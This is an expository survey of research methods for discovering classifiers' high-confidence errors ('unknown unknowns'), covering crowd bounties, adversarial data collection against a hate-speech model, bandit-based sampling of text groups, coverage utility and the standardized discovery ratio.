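A longer version of the study appeared in 2015. In an interview about it with the NYU Center for Data Science, Panos Ipeirotis, one of the researchers, argued that machines implicitly assume a "closed world" made up of the data at hand, whereas people are much better at thinking of examples missing from the data. Ipeirotis was then building a detector of misconduct in financial institutions and had independent financial analysts invent cases that nobody had caught yet or might not anticipate. Such experts have knowledge that an anonymous crowd lacks. But an invented case has no real outcome to check its label against, so the label depends on the analyst's judgement.

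### Rules for workers to contradict

In Beat the Machine, workers had to guess where the classifier was weak. Vandenhof and Law guided workers with simple rules that approximate the classifier's behaviour. Their method needs a pool of unlabelled texts and access to the classifier's answers, but not to its inner workings. The searcher first picks a critical class, the predicted class in which a mistake is serious, which might be "positive" for film reviews.

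A program then uses a version of a standard decision-tree algorithm to look for short rules that separate the confident positive predictions from everything else. Each rule is a combination of words that must be present or absent. One rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" gets a confident positive prediction. Each review falls under at most one rule.

A worker receives a review that the classifier has confidently called positive, along with the rule that covers it, and has three options.

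- If the review is actually negative, it is already an unknown unknown, and the worker reports it.
- If it is positive, the worker tries to edit it so that it becomes negative but still satisfies the rule.
- If no such edit seems possible, the worker rejects the task.

A worker might turn "the best film of the year" into "not the best use of an evening". The new text is negative but contains "best" and not "bad", so the classifier may well label it positive. The edit counts as a discovery only if the classifier labels it positive with confidence above the threshold.

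Each discovery earns 1 point, and each of the three actions deducts a fixed amount. If an edit deducts 0.2, a successful one adds 0.8 to the total and a failed one subtracts 0.2. The aim is to maximise the total, which Vandenhof and Law call utility. A bandit algorithm chooses the rule for the next worker, balancing rules that have scored well against rules it has hardly tried.

The researchers tested their method on Mechanical Turk with about 10,000 film reviews, 500,000 reviews of food products and 5,000 text messages, some of them spam. The classifier was a logistic regression that used the words in a text but not their order. To ensure there were enough errors to find, the researchers grouped the training texts into clusters and removed one. They compared their method with an earlier one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which selects texts from the pool and asks for their labels but never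 changes the texts. The new method's utility was 67.5% higher on the film reviews, 32.1% higher on the food reviews and 68.5% higher on the text messages.

The bandit algorithm seems to have contributed little to this, because choosing rules at random gave similar results. The rules themselves made a large difference on the food reviews and text messages but not on the film reviews, probably because the rules for film reviews described the classifier poorly. Their precision was 60.7%, so about four in ten of the reviews that satisfied a rule did not get a confident positive prediction, and a worker could follow a rule exactly and still fail to fool the classifier.

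Workers have a considerable advantage in this comparison because they can edit texts. The earlier method can find only errors already in the pool, while a worker who gets a correctly classified review can still edit it so that the classifier gets it wrong. Workers also found a substantial number of existing errors, so the gain from editing did not come at the expense of the ordinary search.

It is less clear that the edited texts reveal blind spots. Like the classifier that got "not bad" wrong, this one handles negation poorly, so adding "not" to a text can cause an error even if nobody has removed a cluster from the training set. The total therefore probably mixes errors caused by the missing cluster with errors that any classifier of this type would make. Both kinds are worth knowing about, but more data can fix only the first. A successful edit also doesn't show how often people would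 write such a text.

### Patterns that retrieve more errors

Workers who have found several errors can often say what the errors have in common. Liu and colleagues used this in a 2020 workflow called Patterned Beat the Machine, which Han, Dong and Demartini describe in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021). People first look for patterns in the unknown unknowns. A second classifier, trained using those patterns, then searches for more texts of the same kind.

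For the hate-speech filter, workers might find six pages of abuse against dwarves that the filter passed as benign, and notice that most of the insults are about height or fairy tales. The second classifier would learn to recognise pages like these and pick out similar ones from a large unlabelled collection. The searcher would keep those that the filter passed with high confidence, and judges would then label them.

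Retrieval improves on a plain bounty because one person's insight can lead to hundreds of errors, all in texts that people really wrote. It can also answer the question that the coherence test left open. Judges can label a random sample of all the pages that fit the pattern, including those the filter flagged, to estimate how often the filter is wrong on this kind of text. An error rate of 80% would be good evidence of a blind spot, while 6% would mean that the workers had found a few exceptions.

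Chen points to two drawbacks. Someone has to find and label the first errors, through a bounty or a similar method, and then build a second classifier that works, which is often difficult. If the second classifier learns from six pages that all mention fairy tales, it may miss abuse of dwarves that does not mention them. The workflow can therefore help find more errors like those already discovered, but it cannot replace the search for the first examples.

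In the method of Han and colleagues, people describe pictures in words instead of looking for errors. Asking a crowd to create new pictures would hardly be practical. For each picture, a program lists the other pictures that are most similar according to the descriptions, and those that are most similar according to the classifier's own features. If the two lists differ greatly for a picture that the classifier labels with high confidence, the picture is a likely unknown unknown. The people don't need to know anything about the classifier, so a bounty cannot distort where they look. However, the experiment used existing captions instead of hiring workers, and a description is a less obvious thing to ask for when the item is already a text.

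### Four rounds against a neural classifier

Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators to attack a neural language model, RoBERTa. They first trained it on 11 public datasets containing 468,928 texts, 22% of them hateful or toxic. Annotators then wrote texts to fool the model and saw its answers immediately. The researchers added these texts to the training data, trained a new model and had the annotators attack that one. This procedure, known as dynamic adversarial data collection, produced 41,255 texts in four rounds.

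In 2019, Dinan and colleagues had used crowd workers to break a classifier of toxic comments. Vidgen and colleagues instead recruited 20 annotators, trained them extensively and had two experts in online hate oversee the work. They kept the group small because it takes effort to hire and train people for such material and to protect their well-being. Any wrong answer from the model counted as a success, whatever its confidence, so the collection contains known unknowns as well as unknown unknowns.

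In the first round, annotators could write whatever they liked. A second annotator checked each text. Experts reviewed the 1,011 texts marked as wrong and removed 385. About 65% of the remaining texts were hateful.

For the second round, the researchers gave annotators a list of 22 kinds of text to try, drawn from earlier studies of where hate-speech classifiers fail, such as on altered spelling, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs. Such a list makes the search more systematic, but it points people towards errors that researchers already know about. It partly serves as a labelled error set, and annotators who follow it closely are less likely to come up with something like hatred of data miners.

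Half of the texts in this and later rounds were copies of other texts, edited slightly to reverse the true label. Replacing "black people" with "the local council", for instance, can turn hate speech into an ordinary complaint. A model that flags both versions is probably reacting to the insult and giving too little weight to its target.

The second round also exposed familiar problems with incentives. Annotators wrote many sentences from a single template, changing only the group under attack. They did this partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate by exploiting a weakness they had already found. The next model can easily learn many near-identical sentences but learns little else from them, so the researchers banned templates. Some annotators had also written unrealistic texts to match the kinds on the list.

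In the third round, annotators therefore looked for real hateful posts online and made at least one substantial change to each before trying it on the model. This made the texts more realistic but harder to label. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators that is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third, partly because more of the hate was implicit (24% of the hateful texts, up from 15%). When annotators disagree this often, a surprising answer from the model is less certain to be an error.

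Annotators fooled the later rounds' models less often, and those models were also more accurate on the test texts. On the *HateCheck* sentences, accuracy rose from 60% for the first round's model to 95% for the fourth's. *HateCheck* was not an entirely independent test, however. The researchers included it in their review of earlier studies, so the annotators had probably practised on some of the same kinds of sentence.

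When Attenberg and colleagues considered retraining on the errors from Beat the Machine, they warned that giving extra weight to a classifier's big mistakes can be catastrophic, just as a few outliers can pull a regression line off course. Vidgen and colleagues tried several weightings on held-out data and chose to use each training text from the second round a hundred times, so that about 8,000 texts counted for more than the 468,928 in the original datasets. This evidently did not ruin the next model, perhaps because the errors were varied and several people had checked those that fooled the model.

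A model trained on attacks may still be poorly matched to ordinary traffic. More than half of the texts in the final collection are hateful, a far larger share than on the web. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how hate-speech models handle changes in language over time, includes the models from the four rounds in its tests and warns that this kind of training increases the risk of unrealistic data. The rate at which annotators fool a model is also not an estimate of how often it fails in use, because their texts differ from ordinary traffic and the rate depends on their skill and effort.

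### Workers who use language models

All of these methods assume that a person is doing the thinking, which a company that hires a crowd online can no longer take for granted. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowds to collect written answers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, so many of the others may have overlooked it. Two earlier studies cited in the paper suggest that about a third of crowd workers use language models for writing tasks.

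Almost all of the 44 had expected this, and 31 of them had taken precautions. Most of the 31 had warned workers not to use language models, and ten had disabled copying and pasting. These measures can make cheating less convenient but do not prevent it. To detect it, researchers relied most on writing that looked machine-made and answers that arrived unusually fast, but neither proves that a particular worker cheated. Five of the 44 had used automatic detectors, which are also unreliable.

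Workers who submit text from a language model are less of a problem in a search for errors than in an opinion survey. If the classifier confidently gets such a text wrong, the error is still genuine. The system can check the classifier's answer, and a judge can check the label. It would be more serious if the judges used a language model to do their work, because there is no other check on the true label. A company could reasonably let the workers who submit texts use whatever tools they like and spend its money on supervising the judges.

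The greater loss is probably in variety. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked how machine-written answers affect research, 24 of the 127 people who replied said that such answers make the data more uniform, and 16 said that they reflect a narrower range of human perspectives. These are opinions, not measurements, but uniformity harms a search for blind spots more than it harms most crowd work. A company pays a hundred strangers because each may think of something different that its training data lack. If many of them put the same request to the same few language models, the company is likely to get variations on a few ideas.

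## Sampling groups of similar texts

Workers who look for a classifier's errors have to think of texts that reveal them. If a customer already has a large pool of unlabelled texts, a program can instead choose which ones a person should check. Lakkaraju and colleagues presented what they believed was the first algorithm for this. It sorts the texts into groups, has a person label one or two texts from each, and then concentrates on the groups where errors turn up.

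For each text, the program receives only the predicted class and confidence. The researchers had in mind tools such as COMPAS, a risk-assessment system for criminal sentencing whose users cannot inspect the model. The program can get true labels only from an oracle, which it can query up to a fixed number of times.

The customer first chooses a critical class. For the electronics classifier that misclassified book reviews, this could be "favourable". The search space is every book review that the classifier labels favourable with a confidence above 0.65. Every unfavourable review in that space is an unknown unknown. Favourable reviews that the classifier labels unfavourable lie outside the search space, so finding them would take a second search.

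### Dividing up the texts

The first step, descriptive space partitioning, groups texts that have similar features and similar confidence scores. If a classifier puts two similar texts in the same class with about the same confidence, it probably does so for the same reasons. If one classification is wrong, the other may well be wrong too.

To form the groups, a standard data-mining program first lists candidate patterns, which are combinations of conditions that many of the texts satisfy, such as "contains 'light' and 'easy' but not 'battery'". There can be very many patterns, and they overlap. The algorithm has to select a set of them so that every text fits at least one.

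Each pattern *q* gets a weight, and lower weights are better:

*g*(*q*) = *λ*₁*g*₁ − *λ*₂*g*₂ + *λ*₃*g*₃ − *λ*₄*g*₄ + *λ*₅*g*₅.

The *λ* values set the importance of five terms:

- *g*₁ is the total distance between the features of the pattern's texts and their average.
- *g*₂ is the total distance between those features and the averages of all the other patterns.
- *g*₃ is the total distance between the texts' confidence scores and their mean.
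- *g*₄ is the total distance between those scores and the mean scores of all the other patterns.
- *g*₅ is the number of conditions in the pattern.

The formula therefore favours short patterns whose texts resemble one another and differ from the rest. The researchers chose the *λ* values by minimising the total weight on 5% of the texts, which requires no true labels.

Choosing the patterns with the lowest total weight is a case of the weighted set cover problem, where the goal is to include every item using overlapping sets whose weights add up to as little as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The algorithm therefore approximates the solution greedily, repeatedly taking the pattern that adds the most new texts per unit of weight.

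Suppose pattern A fits 40 reviews and has a weight of 10, B fits 30 and has a weight of 6, and C fits 24 and has a weight of 8. They add 4, 5 and 3 reviews per unit of weight, so the algorithm chooses B, which has the highest number. If 20 of A's reviews also fit B, A now adds only 2 new reviews per unit, and the algorithm chooses C next if C shares no reviews with B. The algorithm continues until every review fits a chosen pattern. A review that fits several chosen patterns is assigned to the pattern whose average is closest to it.

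The total weight of a greedy selection is at most about ln *N* times the lowest possible, where *N* is the number of texts, or about 8 times for 3,000 texts. This standard result assumes that no weight is negative. Because the formula subtracts two of its terms, the *λ* values have to be chosen to keep the weights from falling below zero. Even then, the guarantee covers only how compact and distinct the groups are, not whether the errors are concentrated in a few of them.

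### Choosing a group as a gambler chooses a slot machine

The second step is to choose which group to sample next. Finding out which groups contain errors requires labelling texts from them, and the number of labels is limited. This is a multi-armed bandit problem. *One-armed bandit* is slang for a slot machine, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a gambler in front of several machines that look identical but pay out differently. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, but continuing to try them all wastes money on bad machines. A news website has the same problem when it chooses which headline to show, because it can't measure how many clicks the other headlines would have drawn.

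In the search for blind spots, each group of texts is a machine, or arm. To play it, the program draws a text from the group at random and asks the oracle for its label. The payoff, or utility, is

*u* = *e* − 0.2 × *cost*,

where *e* is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cost runs from 0 for the shortest text in the dataset to 1 for the longest, since long texts take more time to read. An error in the longest review therefore earns 0.8, and a correct prediction there loses 0.2. An error earns the same however closely it resembles earlier finds, and critics later objected that this keeps the search returning to one blind spot.

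The program begins by sampling every group once. After that, it always picks the group with the highest value of

*ū*ᵢ + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ),

where *ū*ᵢ is the average utility of group *i* so far, *n*ᵢ is the number of queries in that group and *n* is the number in all groups. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the group receives more queries. The sum is called an upper confidence bound, or UCB, because it is an optimistic estimate of how good the group could really be. (This is confidence in the statistical sense and has nothing to do with the classifier's score.)

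Suppose the program has made 20 queries. Ten were in group A, with an average utility of 0.5, and two were in group B, with an average of 0.2. A's bonus is 0.77 and B's is 1.73, so the totals are 1.27 and 1.93, and the program samples B even though A has the higher average utility. The bonus shrinks slowly. After 200 queries spread evenly over 20 groups, each group still has a bonus of about 1.03, roughly the difference in utility between a group of only errors and a group with none. With a modest number of queries, the program would spend much of its time exploring.

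### Discounting old answers

Unlike the odds on an ordinary slot machine, the chance of finding an error in a group of texts changes as the program samples from it, because the program never draws the same text twice and each error it finds leaves one fewer behind. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore adapted discounted UCB, a method for changing rewards. At each step, this method multiplies the weight of every past reward by a number *γ* below 1, so that recent rewards count for more. Garivier and Moulines (2008) analysed it in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* for rewards that stay constant for a while and then jump at unknown moments.

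In a search for blind spots, however, a group changes only when the program takes a text out of it. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this fact to replace *γ* with a weight that needs no tuning:

weight = texts left in the group now / texts left when the program saw the reward.

If a group had 40 texts left when the program received a reward and has 30 left now, that reward has a weight of 0.75. If the program has not queried the group since, the weight is 1, however many queries it has made elsewhere. The paper's wording inverts the ratio, which would give 1.33 and make old answers count for more than new ones, but its formula gives 0.75, which fits the stated aim. The program uses these weights to average a group's utility and to count the group's queries. The researchers call the resulting method the bandit for unknown unknowns.

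The weights may not improve the estimate. The program draws texts at random within a group, so the first answer is as good a guide to the remaining texts as the latest one. If 10 of the first 20 texts were errors, the best guess about the rest doesn't depend on the order in which they came, but the weighted average is lower if the errors came early. The weights also reduce the count of past queries, which raises the uncertainty bonus of a group the program has already partly sampled. Any benefit probably comes from the resulting change in the balance between exploring and returning to known errors.

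### Four datasets with known gaps

To test a search program, researchers need a classifier with blind spots and a full set of true labels that they can hide from the program. Lakkaraju and colleagues ensured that their classifier had blind spots by creating a mismatch between the training and test data.

| Dataset | Task | Gap in the training data | Critical class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative | Randomly chosen subgroups of negative sentences | Positive |
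| 10,000 sentences about films | Subjective or objective | Subgroups, removed in the same way | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive or negative | Book reviews (training used electronics only) | Positive |
| 25,000 pictures | Cat or dog | Dogs that are not black, and black cats | Cat |

On the three text datasets, the classifiers used word counts and ignored word order. The main results are for decision trees, with further tests on other types of classifier, including a neural network.

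The researchers never released their code or data, so Bansal and Weld had to rebuild the datasets. For the first two, they trained a decision tree and deleted all the training sentences that ended up in one randomly chosen leaf, or end point. For the pictures, they paid crowd workers to rate how black each animal was from 1 to 5, and removed the cats rated 5.

### What the search found

The results for the bandit are averages over 100 runs. The program could query 20% of the search space, which is a large share. Random sampling would find about a fifth of the errors with that many queries, so no method could find more than about five times as many. At that rate, a platform with a million confident predictions to check would need 200,000 labels.

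The partitioning is useful only if errors are concentrated in a few groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this with entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of errors that fall in group *i*. Entropy is 3 bits if the errors are spread evenly over eight groups and 0 if they are all in one. On all four datasets, it was about 32–37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the texts among groups of the same sizes. It was also lower than with *k*-means, a common clustering method, whether *k*-means used features, confidence or both. The comparison with shuffled texts is safer, because a method that makes fewer or more uneven groups gets a lower entropy anyway.

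However, entropy can also be low when a classifier has no blind spot. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.67 on every text in one group of 100 and 0.97 on every text in another, the groups should contain about 33 and 3 errors, for an entropy of 0.41 bits. Shuffling the texts between the groups would put about 18 errors in each, for an entropy of 1 bit. Sorting by confidence alone therefore cuts entropy by 59%. The scores already predict these errors, which is the objection that *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* raises to a fixed threshold. Some of the 32–37% probably reflects real clusters, since *k*-means on features alone also beat its shuffled counterpart, but it is unclear how much.

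The researchers then compared ways of choosing among the groups by cumulative regret, the usual measure for bandit algorithms. Cumulative regret is the total utility of an ideal policy that always plays the best arm available at the time, minus the algorithm's total utility. The bandit for unknown unknowns had the lowest regret on the film reviews, the subjectivity sentences and the pictures. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with *γ* = 0.5 had slightly lower regret.

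With *γ* = 0.5, a reward loses half its weight at every query, so after ten queries elsewhere, a group's earlier rewards count for almost nothing. By the paper's formulas, that group's uncertainty bonus would then be about 38, while utilities range only from −0.2 to 1. The program should therefore query the groups more or less in turn, whatever it finds in them. If it did, taking turns slightly outperformed the adaptive search on the one text dataset where nobody had deleted a subgroup by hand. But the results varied with *γ*, so the program may not have followed the formulas exactly.

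Differences in regret also depend on how much of the pool the algorithms have queried. Bansal and Weld point out that all algorithms have the same regret once they have queried the whole pool, because by then they have all found every error. A difference at 20% of the pool is still meaningful, but only as a measure of how early an algorithm finds errors.

The researchers compared the complete method with simpler searches. One chose texts at random, another took those with the lowest confidence, and two took the texts least similar to the training data. The complete method had the lowest regret on every dataset. The two similarity searches did worse on the pictures even though they, unlike the bandit, had access to the training data. They can select unfamiliar pictures that the classifier gets right.

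A later rerun was less favourable to the bandit. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* used the rebuilt datasets, drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each, and allowed 100 queries per sample. It scored the searches by the standardized discovery ratio, which adjusts for the errors that the confidence scores predict. On the film reviews and the subjectivity sentences, the bandit did about as well as querying the least confident predictions above the threshold. On the pictures, the two had about the same median score. This is not a failed replication, because the budget, the classifiers and the measure all differed from the original experiment, but it suggests that the bandit's advantage over a very simple search depends on the details of the experiment.

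### Do errors cluster, and can the features describe the clusters?

Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions behind the method. The first is that errors caused by biased training data cluster in particular parts of the feature space. They cite the Beat the Machine experiment as evidence, but its result has other possible explanations. Their own experiments can't confirm the assumption either, because the researchers created most of the blind spots themselves. Removing a whole subgroup from the training data is likely to produce errors that have something in common.

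The way the blind spots were planted may also have favoured the method. In the rebuilt datasets, the missing sentences came from one leaf of a decision tree, which is defined by a combination of words that are present or absent. The partitioning step looks for patterns of the same form. If the original subgroups were similar, the program was searching for gaps that its own patterns could describe almost perfectly. The Amazon reviews are a fairer test, since the difference between books and electronics was not designed around word patterns.

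Later work gives better evidence of natural clusters, meaning blind spots that nobody planted. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) searched for groups of errors among toxic comments in CivilComments, a large collection of online comments. The comments in the group it found mostly express a positive attitude towards minorities defined by gender, race or religion. The classifier tends to treat such comments as harmless, although some are also offensive.

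It also shows why the second assumption matters, which is that the available features can tell one kind of error from another, and that the classifier failed to use them only because its training data were biased. Lakkaraju and colleagues concede that without such features, no algorithm would do better than a blind search. People can express sarcasm or a positive attitude towards minorities in many different words. Word counts would probably scatter such comments over many groups, each with only a few errors, so the bandit would have no group with many errors to focus on.

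However, the search can use different features from the classifier's. Bansal and Weld assumed no access to the classifier's vocabulary and computed their own features from the test texts. A customer can therefore choose features that separate the texts better than the classifier's do.

### What changes with text embeddings

The obvious choice today is a text embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two sarcastic reviews that share no important words could then end up in the same group. The bandit would not need to change, because it works with any set of groups.

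Patterns based on embeddings would be harder to understand, though. A person can see what texts have in common from a pattern such as "contains 'light' but not 'battery'", and an operator could switch the classifier off for texts that fit it. Readers would learn nothing from a condition such as "number 212 in the embedding is above 0.4". It would be simpler to group the embeddings with *k*-means and have somebody read a few texts from each group to work out what they share.

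Embeddings can also share the classifier's weakness. If both use the same language model, and that model places sarcastic praise next to sincere praise, the groups will mix the classifier's errors with its correct predictions. Embeddings from a different model may separate them, but there is no way to tell in advance.

A few labels can help a lot when the features fit the errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested several feature representations and query strategies on toxicity classification. An annotator judges whether errors belong to the same slice, such as toxic comments about one demographic group. On several slices, the best strategies reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available information about slice membership. The most effective strategies queried the comments whose membership was least certain. Uncertainty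 here is about whether an error belongs to the slice. The case against uncertainty sampling still applies to searches for blind spots, because they have to find the errors first.

Grouping errors also seems to help when the aim is to repair a classifier. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) chooses groups of failures for retraining with a contextual bandit, which takes extra information into account in each choice. The full system reached 92.60% accuracy on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs used to test whether a classifier can tell if one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the grouping and selected failures one by one. But the system starts from failures it has already found, so the result is little help in learning how to find them.

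Finer groups also require more labels. Embeddings make it easy to divide a pool into hundreds of small groups, but the bandit needs one label from each before it can use the results. *FailureScope* (2026), which diagnoses weaknesses in language models, sets a minimum of three test tasks per group for a reliable failure rate. Splitting 25 tasks evenly among 25 groups gives each group only one. By the three-task standard, a search over 300 groups would need 900 labels for even a first rough estimate of where the errors are.

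## Which errors a search should be rewarded for

The bandit algorithm that Lakkaraju and colleagues designed earns one point for every confident error, minus a small penalty for the cost of labelling. The reward determines where the search goes and can also affect which method wins a comparison. In 2018, Bansal and Weld argued that this reward encourages a search to find the same blind spot repeatedly. The same year, Karsten Maurer and Walter Bennette argued in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that it also rewards finding errors already expected from the confidence scores.

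### Three complaints about counting errors

Suppose a searcher has already found five book reviews in which "light" is a complaint but the classifier treated it as praise. A sixth adds very little, whereas a first misclassified sarcastic review could indicate a second blind spot. Bansal and Weld's first objection is that both reviews earn one point.

Their second objection is that five errors clustered in one part of a region earn as much as five spread across it, although the spread-out errors give a much better idea of the blind spot's extent. The third is that an error on a kind of text hardly anyone writes counts as much as an error on a kind that arrives thousands of times a day.

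The bandit makes the first problem worse because, once it has explored the groups, its best policy is to keep drawing from the one with the highest density of errors. On the cat and dog pictures, the first five errors found by an ideal version of the bandit were mostly mackerel tabbies near a cage. The researchers had removed black cats from the training data, but mackerel tabbies are striped, so the search had apparently settled on a weakness they had not introduced deliberately.

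Lakkaraju and colleagues had partly anticipated this complaint. They suggested an extension in which the reward for finding a type of error falls as examples of it accumulate, for instance after someone has told the engineers about it. But in 2019 Vandenhof and Law still gave one point per discovery, regardless of what the searcher had already found.

### Rewarding coverage

Bansal and Weld replaced the count with a measure of how much of the pool the discovered errors "cover". They took the idea from research on where to place sensors, in which each sensor monitors the area around it. If *X* is the set of texts that the classifier confidently assigns to the critical class, and *S* is the set of errors found so far, the coverage utility is

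*U* = Σ *c*ₓ · max sim(*x*, *s*),

where the sum runs over every text *x* in *X*, *c*ₓ is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for *x*, and the maximum picks out the discovered error *s* most similar to *x*. Similarity is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 with distance in the feature space. If the search has found no errors, the utility is zero.

Suppose the pool contains 100 reviews that call a novel "light", 40 sarcastic reviews and one review in verse, all with a confidence of 0.9. Let the similarity be 0.8 between two reviews of the same kind and 0 between two of different kinds.

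- The first error among the "light" reviews adds 0.9 × 0.8 for each of the other 99 and 0.9 for itself, or about 72.
- A second "light" error adds only 0.18, because the first already covers the group almost as well.
- The first sarcastic error adds about 29.
- An error on the review in verse adds 0.9.

A count would give each error one point. In a real pool, similarities vary within a group, so a second error among the "light" reviews would add more if it were far from the first than if it were close to it. This addresses the second complaint.

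However, the sum includes texts that the classifier gets right. If the classifier misclassifies only five of the 100 "light" reviews, the first of those errors still adds 72. The utility therefore counts an error as explaining the texts around it, whether or not the classifier gets those wrong too. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that their scheme gives no reward for finding a correct prediction, although it could help to locate the edge of a blind spot.

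### Diminishing returns and the greedy search

Finding the set of queries with the highest coverage utility is intractable, even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But the utility has a helpful property called submodularity, a formal version of diminishing returns. If Δ(*x* | *A*) is the utility gained by querying *x* after a set of queries *A*, then

Δ(*x* | *B*) ≤ Δ(*x* | *A*) whenever *B* contains everything in *A*.

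This holds because the reward counts only each text's similarity to the closest error found so far. Further discoveries can raise that similarity but never lower it, so they leave less for the next error to add.

A greedy search repeatedly adds the item that increases utility most. By a standard result, if the utility is submodular and never falls as the set grows, this search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible utility. The guarantee applies only if the searcher already knows which texts are errors.

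A real searcher has to guess, so Bansal and Weld multiply each text's possible gain by an estimate of the chance that it is an error. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence. The program also sorts the texts into clusters, first by confidence and then by features, and revises the estimate as labels arrive:

*φ* = (*λφ*₀ + errors found in the cluster) / (*λ* + queries made in the cluster),

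where *φ*₀ is the starting estimate and *λ* sets how much evidence it takes to move it. With *λ* = 5 and a starting estimate of 0.2, three errors in five queries raise the estimate to 0.4. At each step, the program queries the text with the highest product of estimate and gain.

Bansal and Weld compared this search with the bandit and with a greedy search that knew the location of every error.

| Dataset | Gain in coverage utility over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
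|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cat and dog pictures | 46% | 48% |

The last column averages 60.9%. The all-knowing search is also greedy, so the best possible set of queries could score somewhat higher, although Bansal and Weld call this search an upper bound.

The coverage search's gains over the bandit overstate its advantage, because the bandit was designed for a different goal. To help the bandit, Bansal and Weld let it pick the most promising text within its chosen group, but it still scored lower than a search that queried the least confident predictions above the threshold. They had expected this, since the bandit's design does not allow for falling rewards. The least-confident search is a more informative comparison, and the coverage search scored higher than it on all four of their datasets.

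### Errors that the confidence score predicts

Maurer and Bennette object to the fixed threshold that both earlier methods use. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on about 35% of predictions with confidence just above the usual threshold of 0.65, so a search there will find plenty of "unknown unknowns". Finding them shows only that the confidence scores are accurate. An operator can plan for such errors, but not for a classifier that is wrong more often than its scores indicate.

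They therefore score a search by its standardized discovery ratio. They adapted it from the standardized mortality ratio in medical statistics, which divides the deaths among a group of patients by the number expected from the patients' initial risks. For a set of queries *Q*,

ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − *c*),

where the sum runs over all the texts in *Q*. If a search makes 100 queries at a mean confidence of 0.8, the scores predict 20 errors. Finding 24 gives a ratio of 1.2.

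Ranking searches by this ratio can reverse their order by number of errors found. A search that makes 100 queries at a mean confidence of 0.67 and finds 33 errors has a ratio of 1, because the confidence scores predict 33 errors. A search that makes 100 queries at a mean confidence of 0.95 and finds only 10 errors has a ratio of 2, because the scores predict 5.

A ratio slightly above 1 may be due to chance. If every query in the first example has a confidence of exactly 0.8 and the classifier is calibrated, there will be 24 or more errors about a fifth of the time. The ratio is also unstable at very high confidence. The expected number of errors in twenty queries at 0.99 is 0.2, so a single error, perhaps caused by a wrong label, gives a ratio of 5.

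A high ratio doesn't always indicate a blind spot either. If only 80% of a classifier's predictions at 0.9 confidence are right, and the errors are spread evenly across all kinds of text, random sampling at that confidence will give a ratio of about 2. Recalibrating the scores would fix this. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, tried to rule this case out by applying temperature scaling to their image classifiers before searching, but it did not always work. One classifier was trained to sort faces by gender in colour photographs and tested on greyscale ones, and even random sampling found almost twice as many errors as its scores predicted. A search's ratio is therefore most informative when compared with the ratio for random queries at similar confidence.

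They also prove that if the ratio's expected value is above 1 for a large random sample, the classifier must be overconfident at some level of confidence. The proof does not cover texts picked out by a search, because these are not a random sample. A classifier that is calibrated on average can still have a high ratio in a blind spot. If it is wrong half the time there at a confidence of 0.9, the ratio is 5.

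### Two experiments with opposite results

Maurer and Bennette also tested the coverage search on coverage utility, the measure it is designed to maximize. On all four datasets that Bansal and Weld had rebuilt, querying the least confident predictions scored higher than the coverage search. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite on the same datasets.

Bansal and Weld searched test sets of up to 5,000 items and report no repeated sampling. Their curve for the pictures stops at 50 queries. Maurer and Bennette drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each dataset, ran 100 queries on each sample, and compared the medians. They repeated the search this often because greedy searches are sensitive to where they start. Both pairs used logistic regression on single words for the text datasets, but Maurer and Bennette trained a deeper neural network for the pictures.

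A search allowed 100 queries in a sample of 1,000 can label a tenth of the items. A search that finds many errors can then cover much of the pool without trying to spread out, which favours the least-confident search. With fewer queries and a larger pool, placing the queries carefully can help more.

The width of the similarity function could also matter, and neither paper gives the value it used. If similarity falls off very quickly, each error covers little more than itself, so the utility is close to a count of errors. If it falls off very slowly, the first error covers almost everything, so the search that finds an error first wins. Both extremes favour querying the least confident predictions, and only an intermediate width rewards a search for spreading out.

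In the 2019 conference version, Maurer and Bennette suggest another reason. On the film reviews and the subjectivity sentences, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, where the least-confident search looks. This may well explain the results on those two datasets, but it cannot explain those on the Amazon reviews or the pictures, where overconfidence was greatest at higher scores.

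In later image experiments by Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, the coverage search and the least-confident search both achieved high coverage utility with 50 queries in random samples of 2,000 images. This outcome falls between the two earlier results, which suggests that which search does better depends on details of the experiment and that neither earlier result holds generally.

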